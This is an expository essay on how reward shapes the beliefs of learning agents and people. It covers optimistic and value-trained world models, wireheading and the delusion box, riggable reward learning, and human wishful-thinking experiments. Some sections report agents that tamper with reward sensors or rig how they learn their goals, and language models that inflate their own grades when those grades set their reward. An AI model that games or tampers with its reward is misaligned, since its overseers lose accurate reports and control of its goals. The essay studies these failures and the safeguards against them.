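The casino example shows why both conditions matter. If the machine is loose, the best policy is to pull every round, which earns 0.15 coins per round on average. If it is tight, the best policy is to sit out and earn nothing. When the objective is multiplied by $t$, "loose" gets a total bonus of $0.15\,t\,\alpha(t)$ in log odds, while one empty tray subtracts 0.85.

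| Bonus $\alpha(t)$ | Loose machine, unlucky first pull | Tight machine, 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| $1/t$ | never tries again | 2 or 3 pulls |
| $1/\sqrt{t}$ | tries again after about 32 rounds | about 45 pulls |
| 1 (constant) | tries again after about 6 rounds | about 4,400 pulls |

With a $1/t$ bonus, the total bonus stays at 0.15 and can never make up for the empty tray. With a constant bonus, the agent keeps returning to a tight machine in 44 percent of rounds forever, because the total bonus grows as fast as the evidence. The bonus then has the same effect as a steady series of payouts that never happened. With a $1/\sqrt{t}$ bonus, the agent wastes about 11 coins on a tight machine in 10,000 rounds, a small loss compared with the nearly 1,500 it would earn from a loose machine.

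This agent fails the payoff-change test, because raising the prize changes its model and so makes it return to the machine sooner. But the distortion is useful because it leads the agent to gather evidence, which removes the distortion as it accumulates. The agent's objective resembles that of Caplin and Leahy's wishful thinker, who weighs how pleasant a belief is against how far it is from the evidence, but the log likelihood measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence in the opposite direction. Their wishful thinker can never believe in something that the evidence gives zero probability, whereas this agent can give a little probability to an outcome it has never seen with little loss of likelihood, and so has a reason to look for it.

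Mete, Kumar and colleagues adapted the idea to large neural networks. Finding the best model under this objective is impractical for a large network, so they adjust an ordinary world model toward it. The agent imagines an episode, and training makes the imagined transitions more probable where the episode goes better than the value function predicted and less probable where it goes worse. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of the agent's actions in the same way. A second term keeps the model's predictions varied so that it doesn't become certain of the optimistic ones.

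They added this to DreamerV3 and tested it on Atari100K, a set of 26 video games in which an agent gets about two hours of play per game. On a scale where random play scores 0 percent and a human player scores 100 percent, the optimistic version averaged 152.68 percent, compared with 97.45 percent for DreamerV3. But two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 54 of the 55 percentage points gained. In Krull, optimism raised the mean score from 8,320 to 16,816 but lowered the median from 8,955 to 7,215, so a few exceptional runs must have produced the gain. The optimistic version had a higher mean score in 14 games and a lower one in 11, and the two versions tied in the remaining game.

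Games with rare rewards are a fairer test because exploration matters most in them. In Private Eye, the optimistic version scored nearly twice as much as DreamerV3 after 40 million steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, it reached the same score with less experience. Neither version scored in Freeway within the two hours, but when Mete and colleagues made the same change to another system, STORM, its average score there rose from 0 to 6.38.

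The optimism has to be mild. Mete and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.0001. Performance collapsed when they raised it to 0.1 in a test where the agent must swing a pole upright and gets reward only for success. Removing the term that keeps predictions varied also made the agent worse.

They also kept $\alpha$ constant, which breaks Kumar and Becker's first condition, so the proof of convergence doesn't apply. A constant bonus permanently distorts the model, even where there is nothing left to learn. Suppose an agent has to take the same gamble at every step, and it pays 4 with a probability of 0.1. Under Kumar and Becker's formula, a constant $\alpha$ of 0.1 would make the model settle on a probability of 0.15, however much data the agent collected. With an $\alpha$ of 0.0001, the model would settle on 0.10004, an error that hardly matters. The neural version scales rewards differently, so these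 figures don't carry over exactly, but they suggest why a tiny constant bonus can work well without a guarantee of convergence.

### Models that only have to get the values right

A designer can also train the model to predict only rewards and values, not observations. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what such a model has to get right. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions if the Bellman backup, $E[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')]$, is the same in both for every policy and every function $v$ in the set. The action $a$ comes from the policy, the next state $s'$ comes from the model, and $v$ can be any function that assigns a number to each state.

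For example, an agent might start at a fork in a maze, where the left corridor has red walls and the right one has blue walls. From the first square of either corridor, the agent reaches a piece of cheese in three moves and gets a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, both squares have a value of 0.81. A model might predict that the agent will enter the left corridor whenever it turns right. Training on values would never correct this model, because it is right about every value even though it is wrong about where the agent will be and what it will see.

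Many different world models can produce the same correct values. In a maze of ten squares, a full model needs nine independent probabilities for each square and action to describe where the agent might end up. Matching one value function generally fixes only one of the nine, and each further function that isn't a combination of the earlier ones fixes another. Grimm and colleagues proved that with enough policies and functions, only the true model remains. This is also why an observer can sometimes recover a world model from an agent's values.

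The freedom is useful when the network is too small to model everything. Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of their models in several small tasks, including a four-room maze and a game of catching a falling object. Agents did better when they planned with value-trained models than with models trained to predict transitions, especially when the limits were tight.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, also tested how an agent's performance depends on which parts of the state its model predicts badly. Their agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six are relevant to the task: the agent's position, the key's position, whether the agent is carrying the key and whether the door is open. The other six describe two coloured lights and two moving objects, which have no effect on the task. Wang and colleagues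 added noise to one model's predictions of the irrelevant numbers and, in another model, mostly to predictions of the relevant ones. The two models' total prediction errors differed by 1 percent, but the agent reached the goal in 97 percent of episodes with the first model and 37 percent with the second.

### How MuZero's model errs

The best-known model of this kind is part of MuZero, a DeepMind system from 2020 that matched the strongest programs at Go, chess and shogi and set records on Atari games. The model turns an observation into a list of numbers and updates the list for each action MuZero considers. After each update, it predicts the reward, the value and MuZero's next choice of action. Training doesn't require the list to contain enough information to reconstruct the board or screen. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets a variant of MuZero's training objective as a way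 to seek value equivalence.

A model trained to be value equivalent may not become so. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (the pole-balancing task), Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and the Atari game Breakout, and compared the models' predictions of reward with the actual rewards. The predictions were almost perfect over one or two steps. Over five or ten steps the errors grew, even for the policy that had collected the data, and they were larger for sequences of actions that the agent rarely took. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later, which limits how much an agent can improve by planning.

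Searching such a model for the best plan can make an agent too optimistic, even if the model's errors are unbiased. Suppose an agent considers ten unfamiliar plans that are all worth 0, and the model's estimates are off by a random amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan will have an estimated value of about 1.5 on average, so an agent that picks it will nearly always be disappointed. Reward distorts the agent's forecast here because the agent chooses the plan whose value the model overestimates most.

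MuZero has some protection against this. Its search starts from the actions its learned policy makes most likely, which are also the ones its model predicts best. He and colleagues removed the search's bias toward these actions and replaced the value network with random play, so that the results depended only on the model's quality. The agent failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the bias restored, planning improved on the learned policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but much less than it did with a perfect model. In Breakout, it brought no improvement. He and colleagues suspect that MuZero's model may help mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies.

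Value-trained models can also understate randomness. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, proved this for models that draw the next state at random. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to an outcome worth 0 or one worth 1, and training penalises the squared difference between the values of the simulated and real outcomes. An accurate model's simulated outcome differs from the real one half of the time, so its average penalty is 0.5. A model that always predicts an outcome worth 0.5, which never happens, has an average penalty of only 0.25. Training therefore favours the second model, which leaves out the randomness. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing at least two simulated outcomes, estimating the variance of their values and subtracting it from the penalty. The variance is 0.25 for the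 accurate model and zero for the other, so both then have an average penalty of 0.25.

The corrected objective favours neither the false model nor the true one, since both predict the same average value. This is harmless for an agent that only wants to maximise average reward, and Voelcker and colleagues proved that a model without randomness can be good enough for predicting values one step ahead. But such a model would be a poor guide to how likely a bad outcome is.

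Developers often combine value-based training with other signals. *λ-models* (2023) points out that value-based objectives alone can be too weak for stable learning, especially with continuous states and actions, and adds a stabilising objective. The measurements by He and colleagues apply to plain MuZero and may not hold for such hybrids.

### When the task or the data change

A value-trained model isn't biased towards good news like the rosy models, but reward determines which facts it contains, and a new task can require different ones. In the maze with two corridors, moving the cheese into the left corridor would make the mistaken model useless. Wang and colleagues tested a similar change in their grid world. They made the colour of one of the lights, which had been irrelevant, determine which of two exits was the goal and which was a trap, so errors in predicting the colour began to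 matter. The rosy model of Eysenbach and colleagues did better in a small test of reuse. In their windy grid, it sped up learning on hard tasks that resembled the old one and didn't slow learning on dissimilar tasks.

The case for optimistic models also depends on the agent being able to check them. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't collect more data to correct an optimistic mistake. Designers therefore often bias the model toward pessimism. RAMBO, a 2022 method that Wei and colleagues describe, trains the model to fit the data while lowering the return that the current policy would earn in the model. The model becomes pessimistic mainly where there is no data, and the policy learns to stay close to what the data covers. RAMBO had the best overall results among the methods its developers compared on four simulated locomotion tasks. The model's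 probabilities still depend on how much reward the outcomes bring, so they are no more suitable as forecasts than those of an optimistic model.

Training a world model partly on reward is therefore useful when something undoes the reward's effect on the probabilities before the agent relies on them as facts, or when the agent uses the model only to compare plans of the kind it was trained on. Eysenbach and colleagues' altered reward undoes the effect within a single calculation, and Kumar and Becker's shrinking bonus undoes it over time, with the help of new data. If a designer drops the correction or keeps a large bonus constant, the same training objective produces an agent that expects a one-in-ten outcome to happen half the time.

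## Reward as evidence about what is worth wanting

An agent can be unsure what it should value as well as how the world works, and reward can be good evidence about what to value. But an agent that learns its goals from reward may also be able to choose which rewards it will see.

### What a reward signal might be evidence of

In standard reinforcement learning, an agent both learns from reward and tries to get more of it. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) argues that nothing in people plays both roles. Innate signals from food, sex or injury are simple enough to drive learning. But if people ultimately wanted those signals, science and love would only be ways of getting more of them, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produces them. Acquired goals, such as the flourishing of one's children, are more plausible as things people ultimately want. But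 people seem to acquire goals by learning, and learning already requires something to aim at.

His solution is that reward signals are evidence of a hidden quantity, basic value, which the mind estimates and tries to maximise. He compares this with vision, where light on the retina updates an estimate about an object, such as its distance, and not about the retina. Reward from a button is then like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its source. Facts can also change the estimate without any new reward, as when someone reads that a donut has 600 calories and wants it less. The theory doesn't require basic value to exist outside the mind, just as we can explain a man's pursuit of holiness even if nothing is holy.

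*We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) makes a similar case using the example of a diner who enjoys escamoles and concludes that they are good. The diner then learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgust, and lowers that estimate. But people feel disgust at eating almost any insect, so the feeling is weak evidence about this diner's values, and on reflection the diner partly reverses the change. Statisticians call this explaining away. Once a known cause accounts for the evidence, the evidence supports other causes less strongly.

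*Reward is not the optimization target* takes the rival view that reward only reinforces what led to it and doesn't express how good anything is. On this view, people mostly avoid wireheading (taking control of their own reward signal) because reinforcement has already given them other values, such as caring about dogs, and they can foresee that wireheading would make them lose those values.

The two views are hard to tell apart in ordinary learning. Temporal-difference learning, a standard algorithm, corrects each value estimate by the gap between what the agent expected and what it got. De Font-Reaulx points out that its estimates still converge to the true basic value if the signal is right on average, but not if the signal is systematically misleading, for example if sweetness stands in for healthy food. Explaining away is a better test. If reward only reinforces, disgust should discourage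 eating larvae by the same amount whatever the diner believes caused the disgust. Even this test isn't decisive, because reinforcement might also have taught the diner to discount disgust.

A follow-up essay, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, considers what reward is evidence about. It argues that a person's values are real to the extent that assuming them makes the person's reward signals easier to predict. It treats a drug rush as interference, like a television screen that suddenly turns half blue. One commenter objects that some people say they love the drug, and that others call the rush interference because they dislike the idea of wanting the drug. If the commenter is right, what people want partly determines which rewards they accept as evidence.

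### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a device that sits between an agent and the rest of the world and can replace anything the agent observes. The agent programs this delusion box itself, as part of each action. They then asked which of four idealised agents would use it:

- The reward-seeking agent sets its reward to the maximum. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.
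- The goal-seeking agent, whose goal is a certain pattern of observations, produces that pattern with the box if this is quicker than achieving it in the world.
- The prediction-seeking agent, which earns utility for correct predictions, feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict.
- The knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

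The reward-seeking agent may have no false beliefs. It knows that the box supplies its reward, and it wants reward. An agent that treats reward as evidence of value should in principle do better, and de Font-Reaulx argues that a rational one wouldn't wirehead, because wireheading would produce misleading evidence about its own target. But this assumes that the agent recognises tampered evidence and discounts it. To build that in, a designer has to specify which states of the agent's world model count as tampering, which is hard if the model is a neural network that nobody can read.

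Language models can learn to tamper with their reward by inflating the grades they give themselves. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models to do a task and then grade their own answers. When the grade was also the reward, Llama-3.1-8B gave its summaries about 0.95 out of 1, while their real score was about 0.05. When the real score was the reward, that score reached about 0.20. When the models graded themselves but the grades didn't affect the reward, their grades for summaries still exceeded the real scores by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grades set the reward. Some of that 0.55 may come from the scoring method, which counts words shared with a reference summary and can mark down a good summary that uses different words. Giving a grade is also an action, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models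 came to believe that their summaries were good.

### Keeping the expected belief fixed

Everitt and Hutter designed an agent that learns from reward without having to recognise tampering. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, the agent has two sets of beliefs. One, $B$, predicts which states its actions will lead to and which rewards it will observe there. The other, $C$, covers what is worth wanting, and gives a probability to each possible utility function $u$, which assigns a number to every state. The agent assumes that an observed reward $r$ in state $s$ equals the true utility of that state, so it drops every utility function that disagrees. It then values an action $a$ by the beliefs it will hold after seeing the reward:

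$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s) \sum_u u(s)\,C(u \mid s,r)$$

This doesn't yet help, because every utility function that remains after the observation gives the state a utility of exactly $r$. The formula therefore reduces to expected reward, and the agent wireheads like any other reward maximiser.

Suppose an agent is playing chess but isn't sure what its judge wants. Losing is worth −1 under $u_1$ and +1 under $u_2$, and a neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent gives $u_1$ a probability of 2/3 and $u_2$ a probability of 1/3, and it can also rewire its reward sensor.

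| Action | Rewards the agent expects | Expected probability of $u_2$ afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral, honest sensor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Lose, honest sensor | −1 (chance 2/3) or +1 (chance 1/3) | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor stuck at +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lose, sensor with signs swapped | +1 (chance 2/3) or −1 (chance 1/3) | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The agent prefers to lose with the sensor stuck at +1. It knows in advance that it will then be certain the judge wanted it to lose. It has arranged its evidence to favour the utility function that is easier to satisfy.

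Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow only actions that leave the expected belief where it is. For every utility function, and every state the action might lead to,

$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\,C(u \mid s,r) = C(u)$$

The left side averages the beliefs that the agent might hold after seeing the reward, weighted by how likely it thinks each reward is. The right side is its present belief. Honest actions satisfy this condition and both kinds of tampering in the table break it, so the restricted agent stays neutral. (The paper counts swapping the signs as allowed in this example, but with a prior of 2/3 it isn't.)

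The agent can still learn under this restriction, because only its expected belief has to stay the same. If it loses with an honest sensor and sees −1, it becomes certain of $u_1$. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your belief that there is milk, but seeing the milk should. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes while looking would violate the restriction.

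For an allowed action, the value formula becomes

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The formula no longer includes observed reward, so the agent can only gain by reaching better states. A designer could give an agent this formula directly, but over several steps that agent would have a reason to avoid learning, since its later self might pursue something it doesn't value now. The restricted agent has no such reason, because it evaluates outcomes by the beliefs it will hold later.

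In practice, the agent checks a simpler condition that guarantees the other one: its two sets of beliefs must predict the same rewards, $B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$. With the sensor stuck at +1, $B$ predicts a reward of +1 for certain, while $C$ gives it a probability of only 1/3. The designer doesn't have to list the ways of tampering, but the result rests on several assumptions:

- $B$ and $C$ agree on the probability of every reward wherever the sensor is honest. The designer has to find a prior over utility functions that makes this true.
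- At least one available action passes the check.
- The sensor stays honest unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. Removing the incentive doesn't prevent accidents or tampering by someone else.
- The agent acts once and receives one reward.

In a toy test with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor falsely reported the maximum. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an accurate sensor. It worked out its prior over ten utility functions from two states where the sensor was known to be accurate. The test confirms the algebra in a world the agent understands perfectly, but we don't know how well the check would work if $B$ and $C$ agreed only approximately.

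### Learning processes that an agent can rig

If the chess agent had started with even odds, swapping the signs would have satisfied the condition, because the expected probability of $u_2$ would have stayed at 1/2. But the agent would have learned the opposite of the truth every time. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops a more general account that covers this case.

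Their main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and lets a parent decide which is the right goal. Whichever parent the child asks first settles the matter. If banking is the right goal, the child can earn 10, and if medicine is, only 1. What kind of learning process this is depends on what the parents would say:

- It is riggable if the child's choices can change the expected goal. For example, the child may know that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", in which case choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the goal.
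- It is unriggable if no choice changes the expected goal. If each parent's answer depends on a separate coin toss, each goal has a probability of 1/2 whomever the child asks.
- It is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts that the child's choices can reveal but not change. This holds if the parents always agree.

Write $h$ for the history of actions and observations, $\mu$ for a possible environment and $R$ for a reward function. In an uninfluenceable process, learning about the goal is the same as learning which environment one is in:

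$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenced. With the separate coin tosses, the parents may disagree, and the child's goal then depends on which parent the child asks. Armstrong and colleagues proved that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function, if one allows a large enough set of environments. This doesn't make an unriggable process safe, because both lead to the same behaviour. In another of their examples, a coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black at chess. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is 1/2 whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the switch, because losing on purpose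 is much easier than winning.

A riggable process can make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1. The child still asks her, because doing so yields a reward of 9 instead of 1, even though asking her is worse by 1 whichever goal is right. Armstrong and colleagues proved that every riggable process leads to such behaviour for some reassignment of its reward functions.

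Armstrong and colleagues also tested the example with Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the value of each action in each state by trial and error. The agent moves around a 4 × 3 grid that contains money, a stethoscope and both parents, with the father closer than the mother. It loses 0.1 reward with each move, and it gives each goal equal weight if it hasn't asked either parent. They compared this agent with a counterfactual one, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked. They treated her answer as correct.

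| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent, by its own estimate | Ordinary agent, by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Two separate coin tosses | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, unknown which | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent wastes moves asking the mother a question whose answer it already knows, because only hearing the answer gives it the more profitable goal. If both parents would say "doctor", it avoids them and takes the money. It predicts their answers correctly, but keeps giving banking a weight of 1/2 because that is more profitable than asking. With the coin tosses, it asks the father because he is closer, and it pursues the wrong goal half the time.

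The counterfactual construction can make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the function itself. If it is instead told to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by doing so. But the designer then has to define that hypothetical situation precisely and in advance. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so preventing rigging may also make it harder for people to correct mistakes.

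*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested a more practical safeguard, which restricts what the agent learns from instead of what it does. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent simulates further training with and without that experience. It then scores both policies by its current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if the policy trained with it scores lower. In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, this agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

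The method needs initial data free of reward hacking, and its guarantee assumes that the current estimates are close to the intended goal. If they aren't, the agent may reject experience that would correct them. One of the grid worlds contained a kind of delusion box, a bucket that made every square look like a watered tomato. For that test, Opryshko and colleagues gave the agent an undeluded model of the world for scoring, so the result doesn't show that the agent could have detected the delusion without that model.

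### When means are taken for ends

The opposite confusion can also occur, when beliefs about the world end up in the reward function. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but if it concludes that she likes vegetables, it will serve them more often.

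In the terms of reinforcement learning, the assistant has mistaken value (the return that a state leads to) for reward. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward function $\hat r$ conflates the two if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it equals

$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V$ is the value under the best policy and $\beta$, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the degree of conflation.

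Even a small $\beta$ can lead to the worst possible behaviour. In one example, an agent waits in a common state with reward 0, passes through an intermediate state with reward −1, reaches a goal with a large reward and then returns to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely. Suppose the goal's reward is 20 and the wait lasts 15 steps on average. A full cycle then takes an average of 17 steps and earns 19, or about 1.12 per step. Now suppose the learned reward function gives the intermediate state 2 instead of −1, because it leads to the goal. Under this function, the cycle earns 22 in 17 steps, or about 1.29 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 2 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, at a true reward of −1 per step.

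With these numbers, any $\beta$ above about 0.13 has this effect. Marklund and colleagues proved that any fixed $\beta$, however small, is enough if the goal pays enough and the wait is long enough. They expect similar trouble in other environments that meet two conditions:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

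A common method of learning rewards from people can produce complete conflation. Researchers show people pairs of short clips of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and assume that they consider only the rewards within each clip. But people also consider where a clip leaves the agent. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people choose in this way between single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. Value depends on how the world works, so people's beliefs about the world become part of the agent's goal. Alice's assistant would have no reason to stop serving vegetables even if it later learned that they were no healthier than ice cream.

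In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned function rewarded climbing, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues imagine a similar failure in an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A system that learned to value the short exercises for their own sake might repeat them forever, since a cured patient would stop coming.

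Designers who want to reward progress can avoid this trap with a method that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. The agent gets a bonus for moving to a more promising state and loses it when it leaves, so it can't gain reward by going back and forth. This preserves the ranking of policies, but the designer has to know which part of the reward is a bonus for progress. Alice's choice of vegetables doesn't show that.

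## How wanting changes believing in people

Alice might believe ice cream is healthy because she likes eating it. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a hypothesis about how the brain could produce such beliefs. He supports it mostly with arguments and everyday examples.

### Two routes from wants to beliefs

Byrnes thinks the brain learns in two ways. It builds a world model by predicting the next sensory input and correcting the model when a prediction fails. It also learns from reward which actions to take and which thoughts to pursue. Reward is linked to thought by valence, the brain's running judgement of how good or bad a thought is. The brain tends to continue thoughts with positive valence and drop those with negative valence.

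This arrangement prevents the crudest kind of wishful thinking. People don't keep reopening an empty wallet in the hope of finding money, because the first look corrects their world model whatever they wanted to see. But reward can still influence beliefs in two ways.

The first way wanting changes belief is by influencing which data people get. Reward affects where they look, what they read and whom they talk to, and their world model learns from what they find. Suppose there are twenty articles on a question, ten for each side, and each is strong enough to double the odds in favor of its side. A reader who starts out undecided and reads only five articles against the side she likes but all ten for it will end up at odds of 32 to 1 in its favor, or 97 percent sure. She responded correctly to each article she read, but she mistakenly ignored her reason for skipping the other five.

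She doesn't need to plan this. People learn from experience that taking a good counterargument seriously often leads to doubt. If doubt is unpleasant, perhaps because her friends would disapprove, the thought of reading the counterargument becomes unpleasant too, so she reads something else.

The same thing happens when people search their own minds for ideas. Someone who wants to open a coconut looks for plans that end with an open coconut, and keeps looking because that ending is appealing. An engineer who looks for flaws in her own design has to keep thinking about it failing, which is unpleasant, so she is likely to stop early. This is one reason organisations give the job to a separate "red team", whose members want the plan to fail. Byrnes expects people to deceive themselves less when they would quickly suffer from being wrong, as with whether they have packed an umbrella.

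In the second route, valence is itself an input to the world model, like hunger or the sight of a face. The brain forms concepts by grouping similar things, and things can be similar in how good they feel. For many people, part of what makes a group a "cult" is that they dislike it. This could help explain the halo effect, in which a good general impression of a person or thing influences judgements about its specific qualities. Byrnes expects someone who likes Amazon to give a lower probability that it is breaking antitrust law than someone who dislikes it.

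Using valence as a clue is sometimes reasonable. A company that makes excellent mufflers probably makes decent tyres as well. If murderers tended to wear purple shirts, people would come to dislike purple shirts, and that dislike would be a useful warning about a stranger in one because it would reflect data they had already seen. They would make the reward-as-evidence error if they disliked purple for an unrelated reason, such as a rival football team's colours, and still trusted the stranger less.

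Surveys that seem to show the halo effect can be hard to interpret. In 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues found that people who rated a technology as highly beneficial tended to rate its risks as low, especially when they had to answer quickly. Byrnes suggests that some respondents took a question about benefits to mean "is this technology good, all things considered?" If so, part of the effect comes from misunderstanding the question, not from distorted beliefs.

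One reader of Byrnes's account doubted that valence has to be an input, since the brain might form the same concepts by observing its own thoughts. Another argued that brains evolved mainly to prevent bad outcomes, so imagining what could go wrong comes naturally. Byrnes treats this as an exception that occurs when anxiety takes control of attention, as when a parent whose child has missed a curfew imagines one disaster after another, although each thought is painful. The objector thinks such cases are central. The exception also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because both avoiding an unpleasant possibility and dwelling on it would fit the hypothesis.

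Byrnes thinks that AI systems would share this fault to some extent if they could direct their own thinking and choose what to learn from. A designer could remove that ability, but he thinks this would make the system much less competent. One critic replied that an AI could adjust how it evaluates thoughts, so that imagining failure carried no penalty while it was looking for flaws. Byrnes guessed, with low confidence, that this wouldn't work, because making a plan and looking for its flaws are often part of the same activity. He expects capable systems to learn habits that correct most of the distortion, as careful people do.

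### Predicting the price of wheat

An experimenter can block most of the first route by showing everyone the same evidence. Mayraz, whose formula multiplies each probability by an exponential of its payoff, did this with 145 Oxford students, excluding those who studied economics, finance or business. He randomly assigned each session to be all "Farmers" or all "Bakers". Farmers would sell wheat at its price on day 100, so they earned more if it was high, while Bakers had to buy at that price and earned more if it was low. Both groups saw the same 12 price charts, adapted from real share prices, and predicted the price on day 100, which could be anywhere between £4,000 and £16,000. In most sessions each £1,000 of imaginary profit was worth £1 in real money, and accurate predictions earned a bonus.

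Farmers predicted £10,118 on average and Bakers £9,728. The £390 gap has a standard error of £130 and rises to £430 when four outliers are excluded. This is a small distortion. If a typical student's uncertainty about a price had a standard deviation of £1,500, the gap would correspond to an optimism parameter $\psi$ of about 0.09 per pound, meaning that an extra pound of payoff would raise the odds a student assigns to an outcome by about 9 percent.

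The true gap in beliefs may be larger, because cautious students had the same reason to hedge as Barron's participants. A Farmer could insure herself against a low price by predicting one.

The bias averaged £579 on the six charts about which students felt least confident and £200 on the other six. Larger accuracy bonuses didn't reduce it. The gap was £206 with a maximum bonus of £1, £461 with £2 and £662 with £5, though Mayraz couldn't rule out that this increase was due to chance. The gap was also larger among students who believed that financial prices are predictable (£587) than among the rest (£201), which suggests that the bias didn't come from students who thought the task was hopeless and simply wrote down the price they wanted.

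Later results cast doubt on this finding. *Farmers and Bakers* (Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez, 2022) repeated the study and found apparent pessimism instead. Coutts found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and Barron found no difference between the effects of good and bad news.

### Shocks, losses and gains

Most of these experiments gave people something to hope for, but *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) gave them something to fear. It reports five experiments with 1,714 people in all. In each trial of the first four, a participant had to say which of two kinds of pattern was on the screen. If one kind appeared, there was a one-in-three chance of an electric shock or a loss of money within the next eight seconds. The participant's answer had no effect on this danger, and a correct answer could earn a bonus, so the best strategy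 was to be accurate.

The researchers varied which pattern was dangerous, so that a general tendency to say "left" or "red" would cancel out. They measured wishful thinking as accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones.

| Experiment | People | What they judged | What was at stake | Wishful thinking, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of a striped patch | Electric shock | 4.1 |
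| 2 | 221 | Tilt of a striped patch | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Main tilt of eight patches | Loss of £1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Whether more of 100 dots were red or blue | Loss of £1 | 8.5 |
| 5, losses | 300 | Tilt of a striped patch | Loss of £0.50 | about 14 |
| 5, gains | 300 | Tilt of a striped patch | Gain of £0.50 | about −5 |

Across the first four experiments, people were right about 78.1 percent of safe patterns and 69.8 percent of dangerous ones. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the threat removed nearly a third of their advantage over chance.

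The results don't fit the explanation that fear simply made people perform worse. Accuracy in sessions without any threat was between the accuracy for safe and dangerous patterns under threat, as one would expect if the threat pushed answers towards "safe". The effect also didn't depend on people believing that their answers controlled the danger. The 81 percent who correctly said that only the pattern mattered showed 8.3 points of wishful thinking, and the others showed 9.7, a difference that could be due to chance.

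Ambiguity increased wishful thinking in all four experiments. In the first, the bias was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 for the hardest. Higher pay for accuracy had no comparable effect on the bias in the first three experiments. In the second, it was 16.6 points with a bonus of £0.10 and 17.0 with one of £8. People did care about the money, since they took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, but each pattern appeared for only a fraction of a second, and the extra effort afterwards couldn't help them see it any better.

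In the fourth experiment, people could look for up to 40 seconds, long enough to count the dots. Among people who sometimes counted, the larger bonus reduced wishful thinking. Those who always counted were right 88 percent of the time, and their remaining bias was too small to distinguish from zero. Paying for accuracy therefore helps if people can use the extra effort to get better evidence, but it doesn't seem to make them more honest with themselves about the evidence they already have.

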